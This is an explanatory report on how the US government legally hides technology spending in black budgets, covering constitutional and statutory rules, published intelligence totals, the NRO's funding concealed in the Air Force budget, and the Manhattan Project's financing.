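# Black budgets and the hiding of state spending on technology, from spy satellites to frontier AI

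## What is a black budget, and what makes it legal?

A black budget is spending whose amount, purpose or recipient a government classifies. The published accounts include the money in a larger total, list it under an uninformative title, or omit it. States have paid for spy satellites, codebreaking, stealth aircraft and nuclear weapons this way. Black budgets are now relevant to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because these models cost so much to build that a state developing them secretly would have to hide the spending as well as the work.

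In the United States, black budgets operate within the law, though the term can suggest a slush fund outside it. Congress votes the money, public statutes specify who must be told about it, and certain legislators may read the details. For fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, the executive branch asked Congress for $131.9 billion for intelligence. It has released two totals but almost nothing else about where the money would go. That figure excludes secret weapons programs that do not count as intelligence.

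### One dollar, from request to payment

Funding for a sensor on a new spy satellite begins as a request in the budget the president sends Congress each year. In that budget, an ordinary program has a line item (an entry with a title and an amount) and a justification document explaining what the agency plans to buy.

Intelligence has its own budget process, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes. The National Intelligence Program (NIP), managed by the Director of National Intelligence, pays for intelligence that serves the whole government. It covers the entire CIA and the national-level work of agencies such as the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs spy satellites. The Military Intelligence Program (MIP), under a senior Pentagon official, pays for intelligence that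 supports military operations. Like other programs, the NIP has justification books, but they are secret and go to the House and Senate intelligence committees. In the public budget, an agency can omit a satellite, give it a code name, or put its money in another agency's request (pass-through funding).

The next step is the appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit public money up to a set amount for a set purpose. Congress normally also passes an authorization, which approves programs and sets ceilings but provides no money. The public text of an appropriations law gives sums for broad accounts, and a classified annex, the secret part of the law or of the committee report behind it, breaks them down. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the president's request under that bill came to about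 $1,072.7 billion, a scale at which a satellite does not stand out.

Congress may grant more or less than the president requests. The Senate committee's defense bill for fiscal 2026 was $21.7 billion above the request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. Only the appropriation sets what the executive branch may spend, so a request is evidence of what it wanted.

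Even after Congress appropriates money, reprogramming can shift it from one purpose to another within an account. The chief financial officers of the two intelligence programs manage this process, and the Congressional Research Service notes that midyear reviews can lead them to redistribute funds. A program may therefore receive money in a year when nobody requested any for it, and if the programs involved are secret, the public has no record of the shift.

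The agency then signs a contract, which obligates the dollar, meaning the government now owes it to a particular company. For ordinary purchases, the company's name and the amount go into a public database under a 2006 transparency law, which does not require agencies to disclose classified information. The government then pays the company, and year-end financial statements follow. Even this bookkeeping can be secret. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a provision that would require the executive branch to use secure systems whenever it obligates or spends NIP money, or prepares budget papers on it.

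### Existence, cost, purpose, recipient

A government can conceal four facts about a program: that it exists, what it costs, what it is for, and who receives the money. It can conceal some of these while disclosing others. The CIA's existence and general role are publicly known, but the government does not publish its budget. A line item with a code name and a dollar figure discloses a program's cost but not its purpose. A contractor may tell its shareholders about a large order from a customer it cannot name, which reveals who receives the money but not what it is for.

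Hiding a program's existence is much harder than hiding its purpose, which takes little more than a vague title. A leak about the price, the mission or the supplier is enough to reveal that the program exists. Officials must also include its cost in another budget entry, because an unexplained entry is itself a clue.

American law allows the executive branch to withhold all four facts from the public. It gives far less room to withhold them from Congress, although the rules on special access programs can reduce "Congress" to a handful of people.

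### The Statement and Account Clause

The Constitution appears to forbid some black budget practices. Article I allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. The same sentence requires the government to publish, "from time to time," a "regular Statement and Account" of all public money received and spent.

In 1967 a taxpayer named William Richardson wrote to the Government Printing Office asking for the documents that the clause requires. The Treasury answered that it published a combined statement of the government's receipts, expenditures and balances, and enclosed copies of some of its monthly and daily reports. Richardson wrote back, quoting the law that lets the CIA keep its spending out of such reports, and asked whether it cast doubt on the Treasury's statement. When this failed, he sued, complaining that the government had asked him to accept a fraudulent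 document.

The U.S. Supreme Court ended the case by five votes to four in *United States v. Richardson* (1974), without deciding whether secret spending is constitutional. The majority held that Richardson lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs before a federal court will hear a claim. A 1968 precedent let taxpayers challenge a federal law only if they attacked Congress's use of its power to tax and spend and pointed to a specific constitutional limit on that power. In the majority's view, Richardson was attacking accounting rules rather than Congress's use of that power. He also argued that a voter who cannot see what the CIA spends cannot judge the people he votes for. The Court accepted that his interest was genuine but called his complaint a generalized grievance, one shared by the whole public.

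The U.S. Supreme Court majority conceded that if Richardson could not sue, it was hard to see who could, and took this as support for leaving the matter to Congress and the voters. In a footnote, the Court wrote that Congress has "plenary power" (complete power) to decide what reporting it wants. It added that the historical evidence suggested, though not conclusively, that the clause was meant to allow some secrecy, and that nearly two centuries of practice supported this reading. The Court also noted there that Congress could pass a law giving taxpayers or citizens the right to sue, within constitutional limits.

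Justice Lewis Powell joined the majority but was uneasy about part of its reasoning. He thought the clause "inextricably linked" to the spending power and said one could see it as "the most democratic of limitations." But he objected to opening the courts to every dissatisfied taxpayer. That objection has lasted, and the U.S. Supreme Court quoted *Richardson* again in a 2024 standing case unrelated to intelligence.

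Congress has authorized secret spending by statute, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether such spending violates the Constitution's Statement and Account Clause. Requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for government records, have also had little success. In *Halperin v. Central Intelligence Agency*, a federal appeals court followed its established view that the CIA's secrecy statutes fall within one of the act's exemptions.

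### The laws that permit secret spending

The law Richardson challenged is the Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949. Its spending section, now in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts the CIA from the ordinary rules on how agencies spend public funds. For "objects of a confidential, extraordinary, or emergency nature," the agency accounts for the money "solely on the certificate of the Director." Normally a payment needs a voucher backed by documents an auditor can check, such as an order, an invoice and proof of delivery. Under the Act, the director's signed statement of the amount spent is a sufficient voucher. The U.S. Supreme Court listed comparable special rules for the FBI, for foreign affairs and for the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear weapons program.

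Congress tightened the CIA's section slightly in 2022. The director must now notify four congressional panels within 30 days after the CIA makes any "novel and significant expenditure." The wording ties this duty to the CIA's general spending power, does not mention the certificate, and does not define "novel" or "significant."

Classified annexes let Congress control secret programs without publishing its decisions. The public text of the intelligence authorization bill for fiscal 2027 refers to a secret schedule that lists the amounts. The Senate Intelligence Committee states that this schedule "has the legal status of public law," so an official who spent money in violation of it would be breaking the law. The appropriations committees and the president receive the schedule, and any senator may review it under the Senate's rules.

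The Pentagon's most sensitive work runs in special access programs, which have tighter access rules than their classification level alone requires and whose existence may be secret. A 1987 law, 10 U.S.C. 119, sets out what Congress must be told about them. By March 1 each year, the Secretary of Defense must report the total requested for all such programs. For each program, the report must include a brief description, the main milestones, the actual cost in every past year, and cost estimates through the fourth year after the budget year. In a separate report, the secretary must justify each new program and identify any similar existing programs. No new program may begin until 30 days after the defense committees have received notice.

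If including certain information in a report would harm national security, the secretary may, case by case, omit it and give it instead to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee. Officials call a program handled this way a waived program. Under the statute, each chamber has three such committees, so at most twelve legislators receive the omitted information, and fewer if one person holds two of the posts. The waiver applies to the contents of the reports, and the 30-day notice is still required.

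The U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* sets similar rules for a lesser form of restricted access. Under these rules, the secretary may skip the waiting period if delay would do exceptionally grave damage, but must then tell the committees within ten days of starting. Since 2021 the same section has barred the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from cutting back the defense committees' access to secret programs. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50, §3348a*, agencies report certain programs elsewhere in the government to only four congressional leaders, the Speaker of the House, the House minority leader and the two party leaders in the Senate.

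The last of these tools applies to the published accounts. In October 2018 the Federal Accounting Standards Advisory Board, which writes the accounting rules for federal agencies, issued its Statement 56, *Classified Activities*. It allows an agency to alter its public financial statements where the true figures would reveal secrets, for instance by reporting one organization's money inside another's. All agencies must print a notice that the rules permit such changes, whether or not they have made any, so readers cannot tell from the notice whether a particular set of accounts has been altered. Someone looking for hidden spending therefore cannot assume that the year-end statements are accurate when checking the budget against them.

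### What the government publishes

For most of the Cold War and after, even the total intelligence budget was secret. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending* reports that Congress twice passed nonbinding resolutions in favor of publishing it, but both chambers voted several times against doing so. The Clinton administration released the totals for fiscal 1997 and 1998 and then stopped.

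The change came after the September 11 attacks, when the commission that investigated them recommended disclosure. A 2007 law, now 50 U.S.C. 3306, requires the Director of National Intelligence to publish the NIP's topline, the total appropriated for its otherwise secret budget, within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year. A later amendment also required disclosure of the amount requested, which the director first published in February 2011. The amendment let the president waive that disclosure on national security grounds, but no waiver followed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Milestone in Intelligence Budget Disclosure*. The federation, a research group, had spent years campaigning and suing for these numbers. No statute requires disclosure of the MIP's topline, which the Pentagon publishes by choice.

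The table gives recent budget totals in billions of dollars. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's (ODNI) *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget*.

| Fiscal year | NIP requested | NIP appropriated | MIP requested | MIP appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 29.3 | 29.8 |
| 2025 | 73.4 | 73.3 | 28.2 | 27.8 |
| 2026 | 81.9 | due end of October 2026 | 33.6 | 30.9 |
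| 2027 | 81.9 | due October 2027 | 50.0 | not yet published |

The NIP request for fiscal 2027 is $81.9 billion (ODNI, *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program*, 2026), the same as the year before. The MIP request is $50.0 billion (Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*). The Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The latest MIP appropriation is $30.9 billion for fiscal 2026, which the department released on October 30, 2026 (Newsroom America, *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program*, 2026). The latest NIP appropriation that can be given with confidence is $73.3 billion for fiscal 2025.

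Comparisons of these numbers must distinguish requests from appropriations, which can differ by billions of dollars. Congress gave the NIP $4.1 billion more than the president requested in fiscal 2024, and gave the MIP $2.7 billion less than requested in fiscal 2026. The two totals also exclude special access programs for weapons and other non-intelligence military purposes, so their sum is not the size of the American black budget.

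### Should the totals be secret?

The classic defense of secrecy is that budget totals and trends are useful to foreign intelligence services. In 1999 Director of Central Intelligence George Tenet, who headed both the CIA and the wider intelligence community, told a court under oath that publishing the total or the request would give foreign services a "valuable benchmark for identifying and frustrating" American programs. A rival service could track the yearly totals, set aside the costs it already understood, and treat an unexplained jump as a sign of something new. The court let the figures stay secret.

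The broad version of this argument has held up poorly. The United States has now published intelligence totals for nearly two decades, and the officials who release them do not seem to share Tenet's fear. The Department of War states that the MIP topline "does not jeopardize any classified activities." Officials have also not always been consistent about which figures to withhold. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Says Military Intel Budget Request is Classified* describes how the Pentagon refused to release the MIP request in December 2011, although the MIP appropriation and the NIP request were both public. The Pentagon published the MIP request two months later. The federation argued that disclosing the NIP request had done "no identifiable damage." This evidence is limited because such damage might itself be secret, but the government's decision to keep publishing is considerable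 evidence against the broad argument.

Tenet's reasoning is stronger for individual agencies than for the total. A new $2 billion program would raise an $81.9 billion total by about 2.4 percent, well within its normal yearly change, but it would raise a $5 billion agency budget by 40 percent. This is a fair reason to publish one number for the whole NIP and withhold each agency's figure, which is roughly what the law now does.

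Richardson's complaint was that people cannot hold a government to account for spending they cannot see. The justices never ruled on its merits. Defenders of secrecy reply that elected representatives see the spending on the public's behalf. That is a reasonable answer for the NIP, since whole committees read the annex. It is much less convincing for a waived program, where perhaps a dozen people know the details and cannot discuss them in public, so voters cannot tell whether those people asked hard questions.

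Secrecy also distorts the figures that the government does publish. The Federation of American Scientists called concealing intelligence funds in the defense budget "deliberately misleading," and pointed out that a separate intelligence appropriation would let the Pentagon report a smaller, more accurate total. Congress has shown little interest in this change. The federation's *Trends in Intelligence Spending, and More from CRS* reports that in 2013 the House Armed Services Committee moved to forbid the Secretary of Defense from creating a separate account for the National Intelligence Program (NIP).

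The MIP request for fiscal 2027 supports arguments on both sides. It is 62 percent above the previous year's appropriation, the sort of jump that Tenet warned about, and every foreign intelligence service can see it. But the number alone doesn't show whether the Pentagon wants new satellites, has moved existing programs from one budget to another, or is planning something else. The only public explanation is that the total is "aligned to strategic priorities," so American voters know no more about the increase than foreign services do.

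## How was the National Reconnaissance Office's money hidden?

For its first 31 years, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) kept its existence, cost, purpose and suppliers out of the public record. Its resources grew sixfold after inflation between 1962 and 1990, according to *4C-1000* (Datema, Faga and colleagues, 2021), a history of the agency's headquarters staff by people who served on it. *Congress and the National Reconnaissance Office* (Laurie, 2001) reports that by the late 1970s the NRO's budget was far larger than what the rest of the intelligence community received. The NRO published both histories and both are sympathetic to it, which gives their admissions about its bookkeeping some credibility.

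The Air Force's budget held the money. It still holds tens of billions of dollars a year that the Air Force never spends.

### A secret that began in the open

American satellite reconnaissance was partly public before it became secret. According to *Out of the Black* (Richelson, 2008), President Eisenhower ordered that the Air Force's SAMOS satellite project stay unclassified, except for its operations and the pictures it produced. Aviation Week reported on the project's new management in August 1960. The Pentagon telephone directory for April 1961 listed the Office of Missile and Satellite Systems, with a subheading for satellite reconnaissance.

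The Kennedy administration ended the government's openness about spy satellites. Soviet forces had shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, and Kennedy's advisers feared that Soviet leaders would feel compelled to attack satellites too if the United States admitted to flying them. On September 6, 1961, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric wrote to Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, to establish a single office to oversee the reconnaissance programs of the Air Force and the CIA. The Navy's satellites came under the office in 1962. By 1963 the office's name was classified Secret and the existence of its program was classified Top Secret.

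The NRO's director typically held a publicly acknowledged job as a senior Air Force civilian, and the headquarters staff worked from a suite in the Pentagon. A small sign on the outer door identified the suite as the Office of Space Systems, according to *The NRO*, a Washington Post article (Burrows, 1987).

The agency's name leaked long before its budget did. The New York Times mentioned it briefly in January 1971. In 1973 a congressional report disclosed it by accident, and the Washington Post followed with a long article. For several years afterwards the Pentagon's press office confirmed the agency's existence if asked, and then it stopped. Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence under President Carter, concluded that the name should no longer be classified, but the administration left office before acting on this. The government officially acknowledged the agency on September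 18, 1992, in a one-page memorandum to reporters. For almost two decades before that, newspaper readers could know that the NRO existed but could not find its money, because the published budget did not name it.

### Inside the Air Force budget

The Air Force and the CIA both built satellites, and they quarreled over who controlled the funds. According to National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) records, the founding agreement put one official from each side in joint charge, but a National Security Council panel rejected this because the work was too important for divided management. John McCone, who succeeded Dulles as head of the CIA, wanted all the money for the CIA's satellite projects released directly to the agency. Joseph Charyk, the first NRO director, replied that his office could not function unless it controlled the release of funds and could move them between programs. Charyk's view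 prevailed. Datema and colleagues recount that the NRO director came to administer a single budget, the National Reconnaissance Program, which paid for every satellite, whichever service or agency was building it.

Each year the Air Force, CIA and Navy program offices told the NRO's chief financial officer what they needed. John Holleran held that job from 1961 to 1974, in a post on loan from the CIA, with a staff of two Air Force officers and a secretary. Colleagues remembered that he kept the details of the whole budget in a notebook in his back pocket. From 1965 the plan went to a four-member executive committee made up of the deputy secretary of defense, the director of central intelligence, the president's science adviser and the NRO director, who had no vote. The committee approved the budget each December and could start a new satellite program without further review in the executive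 branch.

Officials then placed the total inside the Air Force's budget and "fenced" it, so the Air Force carried the money on its books but could not use it for anything else. Datema and colleagues write that the purpose was to keep both the size of the program and its existence secret. Laurie describes the entries as "non-descript line items" in the defense budget, which needed only to resemble the entries around them. Such titles do not show that the money is secret, but the Pentagon now openly labels many secret lines as classified. The Congressional Research Service counted $89.9 billion for "classified programs" in the fiscal 2025 request, spread across accounts for operations, procurement, and research and development.

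The Air Force already launched the satellites, so its budget was a sensible place to hide the NRO's money. Large space bills there needed no special explanation. The NRO could hide the purchase of a satellite but not its launch, so it had to prepare cover stories for launches.

The NRO also paid for satellites in yearly installments, whereas an ordinary program had to set aside its full cost at the start. Its managers valued this mainly because they could change a design partway through. Spreading out the cost also kept a new satellite from causing the kind of sudden budget jump that George Tenet later described as a gift to foreign analysts.

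### Who knew

Congress voted for the NRO's funding, though very few members knew what they were voting for. Melvin Laird, who sat in the House before he became secretary of defense, recalled that only five members of the House Appropriations Committee knew of the NRO's existence and funding in its early years. Datema and colleagues describe a slightly different group who knew, the chairs and staff directors of the armed services committees.

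These legislators asked few questions. The four subcommittees responsible for intelligence typically met about five times a year in the 1960s, for a few hours, and often kept no record. Their staff usually had no clearance to attend. A CIA official said that some years passed without any hearing on the CIA's budget, and that officers "practically had to beg them to hold hearings." Senator Leverett Saltonstall said that there were subjects he would rather not know about. As a result, money seldom limited what the NRO could do. Jimmie Hill, who became its deputy director in 1982, said that in those years "virtually anything that was deemed technically feasible" went ahead.

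### Paying the contractors

The CIA had paid for the U-2 from funds that its director could spend on his signature alone, and Laurie traces the NRO's later financial habits to that project. The satellites cost far more and needed a larger workforce, so Charyk kept only a small part of the organization secret. He explained in instructions from the summer of 1962 that the NRO's program directors would also hold open posts, through which they would control much larger groups. The NRO proper could then stay small enough to conceal, even though the resources it directed in industry were "necessarily large."

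The NRO's program directors reported directly to the top of the Air Force, with no reviews in between. The agency handled all its own contracting. Early contracts mostly went to a chosen company without competition, and they paid bonuses for meeting schedules and for satellites that worked. Only selected auditors could examine the books. These arrangements saved time, which was the stated reason for them, but they also left fewer records for an outsider to find.

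Some of the cost never entered a government budget. Eastman Kodak made the film for the early satellites and, according to Datema and colleagues, paid to develop it in return for the right to sell the resulting products to other customers.

### The White House budget office

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) examines every agency's budget request before the president sends it to Congress. In the NRO's early years, only a few OMB officials were cleared to see its figures. Rising costs made that arrangement harder to sustain.

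The change began before the agency's budget had grown. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Meeting with Secretary Laird, June 8, 1971* (1971), a memo from the director's office, records that its author showed Laird a chart of the budget's fall over the previous two years. The author warned that it was now in danger of "skyrocketing" because the agency was taking on new projects all at once. Laird replied that people were quoting President Nixon as unhappy about intelligence spending. He named James Schlesinger, then a senior OMB official, and Senator Allen Ellender, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee.

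Hill took over the agency's finances in 1974. He had joined the Air Force at sixteen, trained as an aerial camera repairman and later moved into military accounting. According to the National Reconnaissance Office's *In Memoriam Jimmie D. Hill*, he was on his way to a posting in Hawaii in 1965 when the Air Force sent him, over his protests, to its satellite program office in Los Angeles. Before becoming comptroller, he also worked on the CIA's side of the program and on the staff that reviewed the NRO's budget for the director of central intelligence.

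The National Reconnaissance Office's *OMB Meeting* (1975) describes a lunch that June between an NRO official and Don Ogilvie of OMB. OMB's staff felt that they were not really part of the meetings at which the NRO presented its plans, and that nobody wanted their opinion. The official replied that the presentations were for everyone in the room and urged OMB's staff to learn the issues properly. The National Reconnaissance Office's *NRO Relations With OMB* (1977) shows that less than two years later, NRO leaders complained to the secretary of defense that OMB had been asking for "increasingly detailed information" for several years and that the NRO lacked the staff to supply it.

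The new intelligence committees in Congress, set up in 1976 and 1977 after the scandals over CIA abuses, wanted detail too. In 1978 the NRO replaced its chief financial officer with an office of twelve people. It also began producing an annual justification book, which the CIA printed. Inflation was eroding the satellite budget, and Congress would not pay for both of two planned systems, so it told the agency to choose one. None of this reached the public at the time. *Fiscal Year 1978 National Reconnaissance Program* (Cook, 1977), the classified statement that deputy director Charles Cook prepared for a Senate subcommittee in March 1977, came out only in June 2025.

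By the 1980s, dozens of legislators and staff members could read about the NRO's satellites. But they saw only what the agency gave them, and it still presented much of its spending in broad, vaguely labeled sums.

### The building near Dulles Airport

The agency's program offices had always worked far apart, some on opposite coasts, which helped secrecy but led to much duplicated work. Around 1989 its leaders decided to bring everyone together. They told David Boren, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, about the plan in a letter dated September 17, 1990. That November the NRO bought about 68 acres at Westfields, in Chantilly, Virginia, for $4 million. Construction of a complex of about one million square feet began in 1991. Officially, the NRO still did not exist, so the company Rockwell International built the complex to hide its real occupant.

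In late July 1994, nearly two years after the government had acknowledged the NRO, Senator Dennis DeConcini, chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, charged that the agency had never properly briefed the committee on the size and full cost of its new headquarters. Hearings opened on August 10. The projected price was $347 million, later revised to $310 million. Senators objected to the sauna, the fountain and the size of a headquarters still under construction after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

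The more serious complaint was that the NRO had never requested money for the building as a separate item. It had spread the cost over several years within the "base," a lump sum for routine running costs, where no line showed the total. Senator John Warner said the agency had "buried" the funding there and bypassed the normal rules for military construction. Senator Howard Metzenbaum blamed an "obsession with secrecy" that led officials to treat their legitimate overseers as enemies.

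The NRO said it had reported the figures. Its director, Jeffrey Harris, denied that anyone had "intentionally hid or obfuscated data about Westfields," and pointed to four years of letters between the agency and Congress. He said the agency had always put infrastructure in its base budget. Hill testified that ordinary government contracting could not have kept the agency's connection to the site secret in 1990.

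This claim has some support. Warner conceded that the committee had known about the building and that every budget submission since fiscal 1990 had included its costs. The House Intelligence Committee declined to join the criticism. One of its members called the charges of deception "absolutely erroneous" and told the senators to do their homework.

But the Senate committee's staff had a valid, narrower complaint. They found that the NRO had not provided full project costs or presented the project appropriately in its budgets, and that the complex had significantly more space than the agency needed. A joint review by the Pentagon and the director of central intelligence confirmed these findings. An overseer who receives a fraction of a building's cost each year, mixed in with maintenance and supplies, has in a sense received the figures, but cannot use them to decide whether the building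 is too expensive. On this evidence, the agency probably did not set out to deceive the committee. It gave Congress the kind of budget it had been writing for thirty years, which was designed to stop readers from working out what the money bought.

The Senate committee suspended $50 million of the construction money and capped the total at $310 million. Congress also required any intelligence construction project costing more than $750,000 to have its own line in the president's budget.

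### The $3.7 billion that nobody had added up

A year later the committees found a much larger problem with the NRO's unspent money. Most Pentagon money goes back to the Treasury if an agency does not use it within a set number of years. The NRO had "no year" money, which never expired, so it could carry whatever was left into the next year.

An invented example shows how unspent money builds up when an agency also pays in installments. Suppose a satellite is expected to cost $1 billion over five years, and its managers request $200 million a year. In the second year a part fails in testing and the contractor bills only $120 million, so $80 million stays in the account. Nothing forces the managers to ask for less the next year, and if they request the planned $200 million, they will have $280 million to spend on work that is running late.

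Real programs also built up surpluses in other ways. Managers held a reserve in case a satellite was canceled partway through, overestimated some costs, and set money aside for emergencies that never happened. Some canceled programs had money left over. After the Cold War, as launches were delayed and Congress cut budgets, the program offices had good reason to keep the money they had.

The NRO could point to a case where this flexibility had been useful. In 1986, an explosion during the launch of one of its satellites damaged two launch pads at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, six months before an essential new satellite was due to launch. Datema and colleagues write that the agency used carried-forward money to repair both pads and launched the new satellite on time, which it could not have done if it had to wait for Congress.

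But nobody kept track of the total. When the NRO merged its program offices in 1992, each kept its own accounting system, a legacy of the years when the offices were secret even from one another. Laurie concedes that the offices did not routinely report their balances to the comptroller at headquarters, and that the agency did not share them with the congressional committees.

In September 1995 the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the NRO had built up more than $1 billion without telling its supervisors at the Pentagon and the CIA or its overseers in Congress. John Deutch, the director of central intelligence, had opened an inquiry after complaints from both chambers in June, and by September had ordered a complete review of the NRO's spending. The first estimate of the accumulated money, made that summer, was $1.7 billion. A further examination of the books raised it to $3.7 billion.

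Senator Arlen Specter, the Senate committee's new chairman, suspected that officials had deliberately misled Congress, but in January 1996 the committee announced that the NRO had carried forward far more money than it needed and that "their management was so bad they didn't even realize it." The committee's later report found funding "grossly in excess" of the agency's fiscal 1995 requirements and blamed program delays and poor internal controls. Senator Bob Kerrey, the vice chairman, said that no money was lost or misspent.

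Congress took back more than half of the $3.7 billion. It had already cut $1.2 billion from the agency's budget because of the balances, and it moved another $820 million to pay for peacekeeping in Bosnia. The amount taken suggests that the committee was right about how little of the money the satellites needed.

The agency could not reuse the defense it had given for the building, because it had not reported these figures. It could hardly have done so, since no one in the government knew the total. The NRO had divided its accounts so that a spy who got into one program would learn nothing about the others, and this left its own director largely unable to see across programs too. Hill used to advise colleagues who had a budget problem to own up to Congress: "Tell them you screwed up. Tell them you need more." That was good advice for a shortfall, but the system never required anyone to report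 a surplus.

Hill retired in 1996. A new director, Keith Hall, promised that balances would never again become "excessive, untrackable, and unreported to Congress." The agency built a central accounting system. In 2013, its director at the time told Congress that the agency had received a clean audit opinion for the fourth year in a row, which was rare for an intelligence agency.

Official enthusiasm for openness did not last. In November 2000 a national commission co-chaired by Kerrey recommended a new, more secret office inside the NRO, exempt from many of the government's funding rules. "We've got to get back to black," Kerrey said. The commission argued that public knowledge of the satellites had helped terrorists and others hide from them. It said little to rebut the view, which Kerrey's own committee had taken four years earlier, that loose funding rules had let billions pile up unnoticed.

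### The money the Air Force never touches

The Air Force's budget still includes money set aside for other agencies. Officials now call this money "non-blue" or pass-through funding, and they publish its total. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pass-Through and Classified Spending* reports that the Department of the Air Force requested $391.1 billion for fiscal 2027, of which $52.3 billion, or 13.4 percent, would go to other agencies. The year before, the department requested $51.5 billion in pass-through funding and Congress approved $48.3 billion.

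The pass-through's share of the department's budget is falling. It was 17.5 percent in fiscal 2025 and has at times exceeded 20 percent. The pass-through itself would still rise by about 8 percent in fiscal 2027, but the department's total would rise by a third as the Air Force and Space Force budgets grow.

The public figures do not divide the $52.3 billion among its recipients, so it should not be read as the NRO's budget. According to the Congressional Research Service, the other parts of the Pentagon gave no pass-through figure for fiscal 2025, so a reader cannot tell whether their budgets also include such money.

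Several members of Congress have tried to move the pass-through out of the Air Force's budget. In its defense bill for fiscal 2019, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed that the Pentagon move it to the accounts for defense-wide agencies, starting with the fiscal 2020 request. The first Trump administration answered that the effect on national security needed "further study" and offered to work with the committee. The House bill had no matching provision, and the final law left it out. Bills in 2020 and 2022 on the transparency of the Air Force and defense budgets also failed to become law, and members drafted two amendments on the pass-through for the fiscal 2023 defense bill. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that every approach has failed, including proposals only to study the effects or to display the pass-through more clearly.

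The magazine has a stake in this. Its publisher, the Air & Space Forces Association, lobbies for the two services and wrote to Congress about the issue in 2024. The association complains that the pass-through makes the Air Force look richer than it is, and that legislators have shortchanged its aircraft and equipment over time as a result. The first claim is true, since 13.4 percent of the department's budget buys nothing for the department. The second is harder to show, because the committees that write the defense budget know about the pass-through.

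The security case for keeping the money in the Air Force's budget is weaker than it was in 1961. Hiding the NRO's money there worked because the agency's existence was secret and outsiders did not know there was anything to look for. Foreign governments now know that the agency exists, which department's budget holds money for other agencies, and the total to within a hundred million dollars. Moving the money elsewhere in the budget would tell them nothing new if it were still listed as a single sum. A move could do harm if the new accounts split the money by agency or program. The administration may have asked for further study because of that worry, though inertia seems at least as likely an explanation.

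### The budget pages withdrawn in 2017

From 2006, the NRO released the unclassified parts of its annual budget justification books in response to Freedom of Information Act requests. The agency withheld more than 90 percent of the 534-page book for fiscal 2014, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Redacted Budget Book Provides a Peek at the NRO* shows that the rest still had some value. In it, the NRO said its budget request represented "the biggest restructure of the NRO portfolio in a decade." It also described research on finding "patterns of life," which meant using huge data sets to pick out elusive targets without knowing in advance what to look for.

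In a letter dated January 23, 2017, the NRO refused a request for the fiscal 2016 book and said it would stop releasing such pages. It argued that the unclassified items, taken together, revealed connections that no single item did, and that the collection was therefore classified. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the agency had misread the presidential order on classification. Under that order, a compilation may be secret only if the connection it reveals is itself damaging enough to classify, and the NRO had not explained why this one was. The federation appealed. Its list of released books, *National Reconnaissance Office*, last updated in July 2019, has no entry later than fiscal 2014.

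The NRO is right that intelligence analysts assemble pictures from harmless fragments, but that is a less persuasive reason to withhold the kind of pages it had released for a decade without any harm it could point to. The dispute may not matter much in practice, because the NRO also cited a statute, 10 U.S.C. 424, under which nobody can compel it to disclose "any function", so it does not have to show that a page is dangerous to withhold it.

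## How were other secret technology projects paid for, and what exposed them?

The National Reconnaissance Office kept its money in a fenced part of another service's budget. Other secret projects drew on wartime Army accounts, the CIA director's reserve fund, a billionaire's company, or ordinary defense spending that nobody itemized. The atomic bomb project, the oldest of them, has the fullest surviving record of how officials found the money and who asked about it.

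### Paying for the atomic bomb

In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran American wartime science, asked President Roosevelt to move the atomic bomb from research to full development, at an estimated cost of $400 million. In his letter, quoted in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (Wellerstein, 2011), Bush wrote that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", and proposed that Roosevelt ask Congress for another $315 million to spend at his own discretion. Bush also feared that no committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction.

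The first research money came from discretionary funds that Roosevelt already had, as Wellerstein (2013) recounts in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*. Building the factories cost far more. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the work under the name Manhattan District, and Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, names the two general Army accounts that paid for it: the Corps's own appropriation and "Expediting Production," which the memo's author, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson, supervised.

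The Army Corps of Engineers' account, Engineer Service, could cover the Manhattan Project while it was small. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* reports that by early 1944 the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for fiscal 1945. The Army's spending law for that year, *An Act Making appropriations for the Military Establishment* (U.S. Congress, 1944), gave Engineer Service about $2.2 billion for everything from maps to barracks, and $600 million would have been about 27 percent of that.

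The budget heading Expediting Production had looser rules. The secretary of war could spend it on land, buildings, equipment and anything else he thought would speed military production. He did not have to advertise for bids or get the president's approval for each project. In Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who traced the episode, says congressional leaders hid $800 million for the bomb under this heading in 1944.

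The law gives Expediting Production $100, so legislators could not have learned the size of the bomb project from that line. Several other Army accounts in the law also received $100, apparently to keep them open. The bomb's money probably came from the previous year's balances, which another section let the Army keep spending.

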